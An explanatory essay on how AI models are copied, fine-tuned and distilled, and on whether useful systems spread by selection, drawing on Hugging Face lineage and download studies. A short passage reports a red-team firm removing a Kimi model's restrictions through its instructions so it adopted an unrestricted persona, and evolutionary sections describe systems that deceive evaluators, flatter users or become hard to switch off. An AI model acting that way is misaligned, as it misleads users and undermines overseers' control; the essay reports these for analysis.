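# Whether AI systems can spread by being useful, and how models are copied beyond their developers

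## What is copied when an AI system is copied?

An AI model is a set of numbers stored in a computer file. People copy these files, alter them, and train new models to imitate existing ones, often because they found the original useful. Some researchers conclude that AI systems already reproduce through their users, and that the traits that make a system useful or appealing will therefore spread. Others reply that people still choose which systems to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Part of the disagreement arises because "copying" covers several operations that differ widely in cost and in what they pass on.

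### Weights

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text, and it uses the weights at every step of this computation. The weights start out more or less random. A training program then goes through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts them to improve the predictions. As NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on open models, the weights hold what the model has learned. They also determine how it behaves.

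When training ends, the weights stop changing. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model, mostly with free software, without the training data or any understanding of how the developer made it. But the weights are little help in making the next model from scratch, because they don't contain the data or the methods.

### From a second instance to an imitation

People speak of "copying" an AI system for at least seven operations.

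| Operation | What someone does | What passes to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance | Loads the same weights onto more chips and runs them | The whole model, until the program stops |
| File copy | Duplicates the weights on another disk | The whole model, for as long as the new holder keeps the file |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the existing weights further on new data | Most abilities, though tone, skills and refusals may change |
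| Quantisation | Stores each weight with fewer bits | Nearly the same behaviour, with some loss of precision |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights to run on top of the original | Only the change: an adapter is useless without the original |
| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models | Some mixture of the parents' abilities |
| Distillation | Trains one model on another's outputs | Behaviour, without the weights |

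An instance is a running copy of a model. When many people use a chatbot at once, the company runs many instances from one set of weights, and shutting one down doesn't change the weights file. Hardware limits how many instances can run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models (the most capable ones), or billions on efficient open models.

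Fine-tunes, quantisations, adapters and merges are all derivatives, meaning that each contains another model's weights in some form or, in the adapter's case, depends on them. A model and all its descendants make up a lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps such lineages among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, had 146 derivatives over five generations at the time of their snapshot. Eighteen of these came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantisations, and only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. That pattern is common in their data. People mostly quantise a model to run it on smaller hardware, and build on something else. Merges are rarer than the other kinds, and because each has two or more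 parents, they turn the family tree into a network.

A derivative model does not inherit everything the developer attached to its parent. The two models had different licences in about 15% of the parent-and-child pairs that Laufer and colleagues examined, and the child's documentation was on average about half as long as the parent's. A derivative can also lose its parent's refusals. *Apertus* (2025), a Swiss research team's report on its own public models, assumes that further training can reverse any guardrails in published weights, which is partly why the team filtered the training data beforehand.

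### How long a copy takes

A model with 70 billion weights, which is mid-sized today, takes up 140 GB if each weight is stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Quantising the weights to 4 bits cuts the file to 35 GB. Over a 1 Gbit per second line at full speed, the larger file takes about 19 minutes to transfer and the smaller one under 5. The smaller file is also easier to run because it fits on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, while the 16-bit version needs at least two.

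Training a model of that size takes far more computing than copying it. *Apertus* reports that the Swiss team used roughly 6 million GPU-hours to train its 70-billion-weight model from scratch. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so a single chip would have needed nearly 700 years. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, which would put the cost of the run between $9 million and $18 million. This estimate is rough because the Swiss machine uses a different chip from the one priced in that paper.

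Frontier models cost far more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a model from 2025, took 246 million GPU-hours and $490 million to train, with considerable uncertainty because xAI's public statements were vague. A copy is worth even more than the training cost. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which only some $500 million went into the final training of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Someone who obtains the finished file gets a working model that benefits from this research, but not the record of what failed. These sums have probably grown since. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though this broad category presumably includes serving customers.

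The files have grown as well, though not enough to make copying hard. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model at its release in July 2026, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 TB, which would take about three and a half hours to transfer over the same line. A private person can buy a disk large enough to store it, although running it takes a data-centre server. At least one other Hugging Face user keeps the same weights in a separate storage space, as numbered files of about 17 GB each.

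Fine-tuning usually takes much less computing than training from scratch, but the amount varies widely. At the high end, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss team gave its 70-billion-weight model image and audio understanding by training the existing weights on 2 trillion more tokens (words, pieces of words, or their equivalents in images and sound). This took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, a quarter of what the original training used. NTIA points out that quantising or merging models needs no new data.

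### Open-weight and closed models

Whether an outsider can do any of this depends first on who has the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends questions to the developer's servers and gets answers back, through a website or an API (a connection that lets one program use another). VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI wrote that it shared its proprietary and unreleased weights with no one outside the company except its partner Microsoft. A company can offer both kinds of model, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* lists OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among the firms that also offer open-weight ones.

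Models can be open to different degrees. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and methods private. Xu and colleagues call a model "fully open" only if it comes with weights, data, code, training recipes and a published statement of the values behind it. Users must still accept an acceptable-use policy to download Xu and colleagues' own models. Copying depends on the weights. Data and recipes let someone retrace how a model was made, but no one needs them just to run or adapt it.

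A lineage can also include both open and closed models. A company may fine-tune an open-weight model and offer the result only as a service, so there may be no public record of the derivative. Some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through the API, which gives the customer a derivative without access to its weights. A closed model's weights can also be stolen, and RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* examines what it would take to protect them.

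### The parts of an agent

So far "the model" has meant the weights, but the systems people use contain more than that. This is especially true of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing a program and testing it. An agent also has instructions, which are text the operator places ahead of the user's requests. It has memory, which is stored text from earlier steps or conversations, and tools, such as web search or a program that executes code. Ordinary software, often called a harness, passes text between the parts. Each of these can be copied separately.

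Hugging Face's documentation page *Kimi K3* gives an example of how the model's memory works. A user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and gives three of them in its answer. The user then asks for the other two, and the model can supply them because the user's program has sent the earlier reasoning back along with the new question. Nothing from the conversation is stored in the weights, so any other instance of K3 could continue it from the same text.

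Harnesses are just as easy to exchange. On Moonshot's own programming test, K3 scored 72.9 with Moonshot's software and 73.7 with Claude Code, the harness that Anthropic makes for its Claude models. Tools made a bigger difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them. These are the developer's own figures, but they suggest that someone who copies only the weights gets most of the system and has to find some of what makes it useful, such as tools, elsewhere.

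Instructions can change a system a good deal without changing its weights. Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that it got an earlier Kimi model to drop its restrictions by interfering with its instructions. The model then produced text under a new name, Kairos, and wrote instructions for a second, less restricted assistant, which it called Apeiron. By Mindgard's account, all of this took place in text. A stable character like this is called a persona. A few pages of text may carry a persona into another conversation or even another model, though it may not come out the same. Users of closed models can therefore take their instructions, their stored conversations and sometimes the harness with them, but not the weights.

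### Three claims about spreading

"Useful AI systems spread" can mean that people copy useful models. They download the weights, keep them, share them and make derivatives. This requires access to the weights, and it leaves traces that researchers can count, such as files, downloads and records of which model each derivative came from.

People can also imitate a useful model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This requires only the answers, so a model's behaviour can turn up in a competitor's product even if its developer guards the weights perfectly. The new model's origin is harder to establish because its weights need not derive from the original's.

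It can also mean that models copy themselves. In the strict sense, self-replication happens when an AI system sets up a working copy of itself without a person doing it. The system would have to reach its own weights, move them, find hardware and keep the copy running, and the 19 minutes of transfer may well be the easiest part. An agent that starts more instances through its developer's service has not self-replicated in this sense, because the weights stay on machines that the developer can switch off. The Kimi model had not self-replicated either when it wrote instructions for Apeiron.

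A million downloads are evidence that people copy a model, but almost no evidence about whether it could copy itself. The remedies also differ, because withholding weights hinders people who want the file but does little to stop people who want to reproduce the behaviour. Each time people copy or imitate a model, someone decides to do it, but the two sides disagree about whether all those separate decisions amount to control over which systems spread.

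## How could being useful make an AI system multiply?

The idea that machines breed through the people who use them is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, suggested that machines descend from one another much as animals do. Watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day replace clocks entirely. Some machines had useless parts left over from older designs. Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants.

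The letter is partly a joke, with remarks about courtship between steam engines, but Butler did address the objection that machines don't have young. He granted that they depended on people even for "the continuance of their species", and wrote that their reproduction would always remain in human hands. A few lines later he was less sure, because machines were already helping to make machines and people stood to gain from taking this further. The letter was the first part he wrote of what became his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where he argued that needing help to reproduce doesn't mean having no reproductive system. Red clover needs bumblebees to carry its pollen, and he counted the bees as part of the clover's reproductive system. People could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

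The comparison works up to a point, since something can depend on another species to reproduce and still be subject to selection. But a bee doesn't intend to change the clover it pollinates, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model changes it on purpose and could choose not to. Later writers have therefore argued from general conditions for natural selection, which can hold whoever does the copying.

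### The conditions for natural selection

Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, formulated three such conditions. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the ones they came from (inheritance), and some variants must leave more copies than others. None of these conditions requires genes or life, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three.

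Variation is the easiest condition to accept. Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than a single dominant one, because individuals, companies and armies want systems for different purposes and will adapt general models to suit them. He adds that variety makes a population more resilient, just as farmers plant several kinds of seed so that one disease can't destroy the whole field. This gives people a reason to want variety but doesn't guarantee it. The number of models on Hugging Face shows that there is plenty in practice.

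Hendrycks calls inheritance "retention", which requires only that each generation copies, learns from or is influenced by an earlier one. A company that trains a model from scratch still reuses architectures (the layout of the computation), datasets and training environments that worked before. Modern chemistry descends from alchemy in this sense, because people taught each other ideas, kept the ones that explained something and dropped the rest.

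AI development almost certainly meets such a weak condition. But selection can build up a trait only to the extent that descendants keep it. A fine-tune that starts from all of its parent's weights and a rival product that borrows one design idea both count as retention, so a prediction that holds for the fine-tune may be useless for the rival product.

Some AI systems have more copies than others, but it is harder to say why. Hendrycks defines a system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates. By that definition, a system that spreads widely is fit even if it spread through luck or a large advertising budget. The claim that the fittest systems spread is therefore informative only if someone names a trait in advance and explains how it leads to copies.

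Hendrycks names some traits that could help an AI system spread. People are more likely to adopt a system that is useful to them, or one that only appears useful, for example because it tells them what they expect to hear. Operators keep a system longer if it is hard to switch off. With more influence and resources, a system will be better at its owner's tasks and could also get more people to adopt it.

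*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing each system's descendants receive. If deceiving the human evaluators brings a system more computing than its real ability would alone, selection favours both ability and deception. In this model, a system's spread therefore depends on how useful it seems to the people who allocate the computing. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, suggests basing the allocation on performance in a well-defined task instead of human judgement.

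Starting from the same premise, Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfish systems, while *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people who select AI for usefulness will get submissive ones.

### From usefulness to copies

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026), who work on finance at MIT, describe model lineages as replicating through deployment and distillation, varying through training, and competing for computing, capital and attention. An AI system does not have to intend to reproduce for this to happen. Lo and Zhao also ask when such a process favours behaviour that benefits people. A more basic question is what a useful system passes on to the systems that its success brings about.

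A useful system multiplies most directly by earning revenue. Customers pay for it, and its developer starts more instances to serve them. The new instances inherit all of the system's traits but run only as long as there is demand. There can be very many of them. According to Lo and Zhao, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

Revenue also pays for the next model, but how much carries over from the previous one varies. Some developers train the existing weights further, as the Swiss team did for Apertus 1.5. Others train new weights with much of the same data, code and staff. In the extreme case only the brand stays the same, and a customer who has used one product through several versions may end up with a model that shares no weights with the original.

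A successful product also attracts imitators. Hendrycks illustrates this with web browsers. Features such as tabbed browsing and pop-up blocking led people to download Google's Chrome, while Microsoft's once dominant Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and insecure. In 2022 Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in favour of its newer browser, Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome multiplied in the sense that its technology spread to another company's users, but Google gained no customers from this. A company that imitates a rival's AI model may copy its design, if the rival has published it, or its behaviour, by distillation.

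A model can spread through derivatives that outsiders build, but this depends on their having access to its weights as well as on its usefulness. Inheritance in this case comes closest to the biological kind. The original developer doesn't have to earn anything from a derivative or even know that it exists.

Organisations may also come to depend on a system. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one that is easy to deactivate and another so integrated into a company's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. The company is much more likely to deactivate the first. Such dependence keeps existing copies running without producing new ones. It also gives people a reason to restore those copies after a failure, which is the human response at the centre of Lo and Zhao's model.

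In this case, a customer's reliance on the supplier may outlast both the weights and the design of any one model. A company that has written its instructions, stored its records and trained its staff around one supplier's service will probably take that supplier's next model, even if the weights are entirely new. This route has the weakest connection to usefulness, since a company can keep using a system long after better ones have appeared if switching would cost too much.

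These differences affect which traits can spread. People who copy weights copy everything in them, including habits nobody chose and flaws nobody has noticed. A rival that borrows a published design copies roughly the features it saw and wanted. If a customer is loyal to a brand, almost any trait may change from one version to the next. The argument that useful systems multiply is therefore strongest for derivatives and instances, and fairly weak for successors and imitations.

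### The assumption that success leads to copying

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, puts the argument in formal terms. Most of the paper concerns a different question, namely which differences between states of the world a model must keep apart in order to predict text well. One part, however, treats whole trained models as organisms in an evolving population. Training a single model then corresponds to the growth of one organism, and selection begins when people decide which finished models to copy, modify, keep or abandon. The paper's Proposition 43 has four conditions:

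- Descendant models inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or dataset.
- Lineages differ in how they represent the world, because of changes that their descendants inherit.
- The more success people expect a lineage to have in deployment, the more likely they are to copy it, keep it, fine-tune it, distil it or train further models from it.
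- Success in deployment depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

If all four conditions hold, AI models form a Darwinian population. The proof is only a few lines long because the conditions already include heredity, variation and differences in copying. It is valid, but it can't settle the dispute because it assumes that success makes copying more likely, which is what a sceptic would question.

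A model's success may not lead to more copying. Its developer might respond by guarding the weights more closely, or retire a popular model because a newer one is cheaper to run. Outsiders may pick a parent model for its licence, or because it fits on the chips they own. Dalla Riva's table equates fitness with performance on benchmarks (standard tests), but people choose software for many other reasons. Still, few people will fine-tune a model that works badly, and a company without customers or investors can't pay for a successor. Some positive relation between success and copying therefore seems likely, but it would take evidence to show how strong it is and whether it holds for closed models as well as open ones.

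Dalla Riva's experiments don't answer them, and were not meant to. They use a very small language model trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. In a simulated population of such models, selection weakly but persistently reduced the average error over the generations. The simulation follows a standard biological model in which fitter parents have a better chance of leaving offspring. It can therefore confirm that the mathematics describes such a population, but it can't show whether developers and users behave like the simulation. Dalla Riva acknowledges this and considers the assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets.

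According to the same analysis, selection between models could spread abilities that ordinary training may develop only weakly. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Whether a proof is valid or a program correct may hardly affect that prediction, so this training may teach the model little about either. But both may matter a great deal to users and for benchmark scores. If people keep and build on the models that get proofs and programs right, these abilities can become common.

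### How quickly a lineage gains ground

Suppose now that the disputed assumption is true and that a more useful lineage does leave more descendants. A simple formula, the replicator equation, then gives each lineage's share of the population after one round of copying:

new share = old share × own copying rate ÷ average copying rate

A lineage's copying rate is the number of descendants each member leaves per cycle, and the average rate weights each lineage by its current share. For example, suppose a population of 100 models has 10 from a useful lineage and 90 from its rival. In each cycle, each useful model leaves 3 descendants, each rival leaves 2, and the descendants replace their parents. The average rate at the start is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1, so the useful lineage's share after one cycle is 0.1 × 3 ÷ 2.1, or about 14%. Repeating the calculation for later cycles gives the following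 figures.

| Cycle | Useful lineage | Rival lineage | Useful lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 1 | 30 | 180 | 14% |
| 2 | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| 3 | 270 | 720 | 27% |
| 4 | 810 | 1,440 | 36% |
| 5 | 2,430 | 2,880 | 46% |
| 6 | 7,290 | 5,760 | 56% |

The useful lineage overtakes its rival in the sixth cycle, although the rival has kept growing and now has 64 times as many members as at the start. Selection in this sense concerns each lineage's share of the total, so a model's share can shrink even while more people use it every year.

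A smaller advantage takes many more cycles to have the same effect. With 2.1 descendants against 2, a lead of 5%, the useful lineage would need 46 cycles to pass the halfway mark. The time this takes also depends on the length of a cycle. Six cycles take six years if each one is a developer's annual release, and six weeks if hobbyists fine-tune and share a new batch of models every week. Hendrycks similarly says that the number of generations matters, rather than the time that passes.

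Only the ratio between the two rates affects the shares. If both doubled, to 6 and 4, every percentage in the table would stay the same. Usefulness can therefore bring large benefits without increasing a lineage's share. Lo and Zhao consider an AI lineage that helps people at some disadvantage to itself, and so makes the human population larger or more capable. People can then support more AI systems of every kind, including those that contributed nothing. The helpful lineage's competitors share the gain without bearing any of the disadvantage. Helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support towards the lineages that helped them. Buying a subscription or downloading a particular model does this to some extent, but a general rise in spending on AI does not.

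Selection also reduces the variation it depends on. In the example, the average copying rate rises from 2.10 to 2.14 in the first cycle. That gain equals the variance of the copying rates (0.09) divided by their average (2.1). Harris derives this relation, a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem in biology, for populations without mutation. Once every member has the same copying rate, the variance is zero and the average stops rising unless someone introduces a new variant.

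### Where the biological model breaks

The calculation so far assumes that descendants are exactly like their parents. The Price equation drops this assumption and divides the change in a trait into one part due to selection and another due to differences between parents and offspring. Suppose that one in three descendants of the useful lineage loses the trait that people liked, perhaps through careless fine-tuning, and from then on is copied at the rival's rate. Selection alone would raise the trait's share in the first cycle from 10% to 14.3%, but the losses take away 4.8 percentage points, leaving 9.5%. The trait becomes rarer even though models that have it still leave 50% more descendants than the others. A model that stays good when amateurs modify it could therefore do better in the long run than a superior one that is easy to spoil. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the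 flattest".

Unlike genetic mutations, which are random and mostly small, changes to AI models are usually deliberate and may be very large. Harris argues that an advanced AI could design a direct descendant that has little in common with it. Harris therefore replaces the usual picture of small, reversible steps with a branching tree of designs that runs only forwards. Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If each design leads to exactly one successor, fitness can follow any sequence, including a steady decline to zero. To prove that fitness approaches the highest reachable level, Harris has to assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. People could provide such a line by keeping and copying a file of weights, but a company that redesigns its model from scratch each year does not, unless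 it also keeps the old model in use.

Traits also pass between AI lineages, much more easily than between animal lineages. Suppose that after three cycles the rival's developer works out what people like about the useful lineage and adds it to its own models. Every model now has the trait and both lineages leave 3 descendants per cycle, so the useful lineage's share stays at 27% permanently. Dalla Riva regards such borrowing as harmless, since it only helps the population reach the same result sooner. That is reasonable for predicting which abilities will become common, but borrowing can stop a particular AI system from gaining on its rivals by being useful.

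Dalla Riva lists some departures that would undermine the model. Copying rates may depend strongly on how common each lineage already is, perhaps because a popular model attracts tools and tutorials that make it easier to use. The conditions of deployment may change quickly, or engineers may change what the models are competing for. Commercial AI probably has all of these to some degree. Assuming that the copying rate stays at 3 for six cycles is a convenient simplification, and a generous one given that new models arrive every few months.

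The developer can also decide to end a thriving lineage of models, a power with no exact counterpart in biology. Butler treated this power as the test of who was in charge. His letter to The Press ends with a call to destroy every machine, and he added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. In Harris's model, people set the copying rates because they control the computing resources, even though they can't control which successors an AI proposes. Lo and Zhao likewise accept that people still have considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and replicated.

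When a developer stops copying a model, the effect depends on who else is copying it. If the useful lineage is a closed model and its developer shuts it down after five cycles, its copying rate drops to zero and its share falls from 46% to zero in one step. But if the weights are public, the developer might make only one of the 3 descendants per cycle, while outsiders make the other two. When the developer stops, the rate falls from 3 to 2, the same as the rival's. The lineage's share then stays at 46%, and its numbers continue to double every cycle.

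## Do the models that people find useful leave more descendants?

The argument that useful AI systems multiply assumes that success leads to more copying. Hugging Face has the best public records for checking this, because people who upload a model there can name the model they made it from. The site held 2,556,240 models in February 2026, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), up from 1.86 million in Laufer and colleagues' 2025 snapshot. These records cover only open-weight models.

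### Family trees built from tags

Each model on the site has a metadata record that lists details such as its licence, languages, task and number of downloads. If the uploader has declared a parent, the record also has a tag with the parent's name and the type of derivation, such as fine-tune or merge. Laufer and colleagues collected the records of all public models and linked each model to its declared parents. A family is a set of models connected by these links. Different sizes of one model often end up in separate families, because no tag connects them. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same snapshot but groups language models by name, so "family" means something different in the two papers.

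The deepest families span nearly 40 generations, but most fine-tunes are only one step from the model that started the family. To compare relatives, Laufer and colleagues looked only at fine-tunes, the derivatives that people most often build on. They counted 191,072 pairs of parent and child but only 40,922 pairs of grandparent and grandchild, so about four in five of these fine-tunes have no recorded grandparent. They also counted nearly 120 million pairs of siblings, which implies that the average fine-tune shares its parent with about 1,250 others. A few base models therefore have huge numbers of children, most of which have no children of their own. Animal breeders can change a trait a great deal by selecting over many generations, but few model lineages have had that many yet.

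The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Growth would never slow if the copying rate were constant, so the rate must fall as a family ages. Newer base models may draw people away, or people may run out of obvious things to make from the old one. Many products and ideas spread along such curves, and a fashionable model could produce the same curve as a useful one.

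### Labels in place of genes

Laufer and colleagues treat a model's metadata as its DNA. They also analysed model cards, the pages where uploaders describe their models, but did not examine the weights or test how any model behaves.

The main measure counts the terms in two models' metadata, gives less weight to terms that are common across the whole site, and calculates how closely the two lists match. The score is 1 if both lists have the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they share none. Five other versions, which used model cards or other ways of comparing text, gave broadly similar results. Members of a family resemble each other more than random pairs do, and close relatives mostly resemble each other more than distant relatives do.

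However, siblings are more alike than a parent and its child, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If each fine-tune changed 10 of its parent's 100 labels at random, each child would differ from the parent in 10 labels, while two siblings would usually differ from each other in almost 20. Siblings can be more alike only if they change many of the same labels in the same way.

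The changes follow consistent directions. Licences mostly change from restrictive ones, such as those that Google and Meta wrote for their Gemma and Llama models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences in a single order that fits 84% of the licence changes they observed. Some of these changes probably break the parent's terms, since the Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the ones that remain are usually English. About 30% of derivatives have a model card labelled as automatically generated. The stated task changes in 23% of cases, typically from a basic one, such as filling in a missing word, to generating or classifying text.

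Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures on developers, such as strong demand for English-language models and a preference for openness that outweighs the fear of legal action. But the trends could also come from how people fill in model cards. Someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text will probably tag it as English even if it still writes good French. Two people who use the same training software may get similar cards from it, which would make sibling models look alike even if their weights had changed in different ways. If someone removes a model's refusals, the derivative can keep all of its parent's labels. The study is good evidence of how people label and license what they copy, but it doesn't show whether the traits that users like survive from one model to the next.

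### Downloads, descendants and use

In the same snapshot, the most downloaded model was Falconsai's nsfw_image_detection, a filter that recognises explicit images. The model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. A website can block explicit images with the filter as it is, so it has little reason to make a new version. People who generate images often want a particular style or character, which they can get by training an adapter. The number of children a model has therefore depends on how much people want to change it as well as on how much they use it.

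In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads more closely, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads. The other million or so models on the site accounted for 2.4% of downloads, so most uploads have hardly any users.

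In these figures, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Among models less than a year old, the most downloaded developer in the year to August 2025 was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. This group specialises in converting other developers' models into smaller or more convenient formats. Longpre and colleagues credit such downloads to the converting group in some analyses and to the base model's developer in others. Both choices are defensible, but the first can make a base model seem little used even when its quantised copies are widely downloaded.

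*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models. By March 2026, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942.1 million times, about twice as often as Meta's Llama models. Qwen's lead in descendants was even larger. The report counted only descendants with more than five downloads and excluded conversions for local use, such as those lmstudio-community makes. It also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models.

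| Measure | Period | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads (Lambert and Brand) | To March 2026 | Qwen 942.1 million, Llama 476.0 million |
| Downloads of models under a year old, at most one per user per day (Longpre and colleagues) | Year to August 2025 | lmstudio-community 16.4%, DeepSeek 9.6%, Comfy 5.4%, Qwen 4.6% |
| New derivatives (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Llama 11% |
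| Text processed by open models through OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% |

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is well ahead of Qwen in the second row. But it had only 128.2 million total downloads by January 2026, far fewer than Qwen. The two studies cover different periods and different ranges of models, but repeated automatic downloads of Qwen's small models probably explain part of the difference. DeepSeek also has few derivatives for the amount of use it gets. Its main models have several hundred billion weights, and few people can afford to fine-tune models that large.

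The amount of text a model processes comes closest to measuring its usefulness, since people mostly send requests because they want the answers. But Longpre and colleagues considered and rejected OpenRouter because its users and its choice of models are not typical, and it misses everyone who runs a model on their own hardware. Downloads cover more people, but each download is itself a copy, so using downloads to show that useful models get copied is nearly circular. A fair test needs a measure of usefulness that doesn't count copies, such as comparisons in which people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote them.

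Companies also build on each other's weights. According to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B combines an image-reading model from Google with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek further trained Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own R1 model. One of the resulting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026 in Lambert and Brand's data, compared with 24.8 million for R1 itself. The distilled model's weights come from Alibaba's model and much of its behaviour from DeepSeek's, but a count by uploader attributes it entirely to DeepSeek.

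### Other reasons for a large family

Some of the timing suggests that quality comes before popularity. On Arena, a site for blind comparisons, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, and Chinese models took the lead in total downloads in July 2025. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choose the best open model by default. However, DeepSeek V3 took the lead on Arena, while most of the later growth in downloads and derivatives went to Qwen. The quality of DeepSeek's largest model doesn't explain why people copied Qwen's small ones. Qwen's small models may have been the best of their size, but the Arena comparison covers only each country's best model.

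Size clearly matters a great deal. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. A model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly because it is cheaper to run. To allow for this, they compare each model only with others of similar size and at the same age:

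relative adoption = the model's downloads after a given number of days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after the same number of days

On this measure, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after 180 days, meaning it had about 20 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 at every point checked, although its developer was one of the best known in the field. By May 2026, though, V3.2 was the fourth most downloaded model in its class, so early figures can be misleading.

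Software also downloads models without anyone using them. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that automatic tests for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, keep downloading an old model called OPT-125M, so they often count only downloads within a year of a model's release. Automation can also distort the number of derivatives. Lambert and Brand report that Qwen became the most popular base model as early as June 2024, but they attribute most of that month's spike to spam that got through their filter. Llama then led in the second half of the year.

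A model family that started early can keep gaining derivatives after people have moved on to other models. Llama's share of the text processed through OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. (The data include only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them.) Yet Llama still accounted for roughly 10% of new derivatives, even though Meta released few new models. Developers may have had working code, tutorials and earlier experiments for Llama and seen no reason to start again with another model. This is similar to what biologists call a founder effect, in which the first few members of a population shape what it looks like much later.

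Fame is harder to separate from quality because good models tend to become famous. Laufer and colleagues found that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those given to scientific papers, get 29 times as many downloads as models without one. Adding an identifier doesn't improve a model, but it may make the model easier to find or seem more trustworthy, or the developers who get one may already be better known.

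The effect of licences is also unclear. Lambert and Brand attribute much of Llama 3's adoption to its permissive licence and its range of sizes, but Laufer and colleagues class the Llama licences as restrictive. Uploaders frequently switch to looser licences, which suggests that many of them pay little attention to the original terms. Companies with lawyers probably take more care, so a restrictive licence could reduce commercial derivatives with little effect on hobbyists.

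### Finding parents that nobody declared

All these counts of derivatives depend on uploaders naming the parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face declare no parent. Some of these are new, but others must be unlabelled derivatives. If people who build on Llama declare it more or less often than people who build on Qwen, a comparison of the two families will be wrong. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to look up the derivations of their 2,875 most downloaded models, but nobody could do this by hand for two million.

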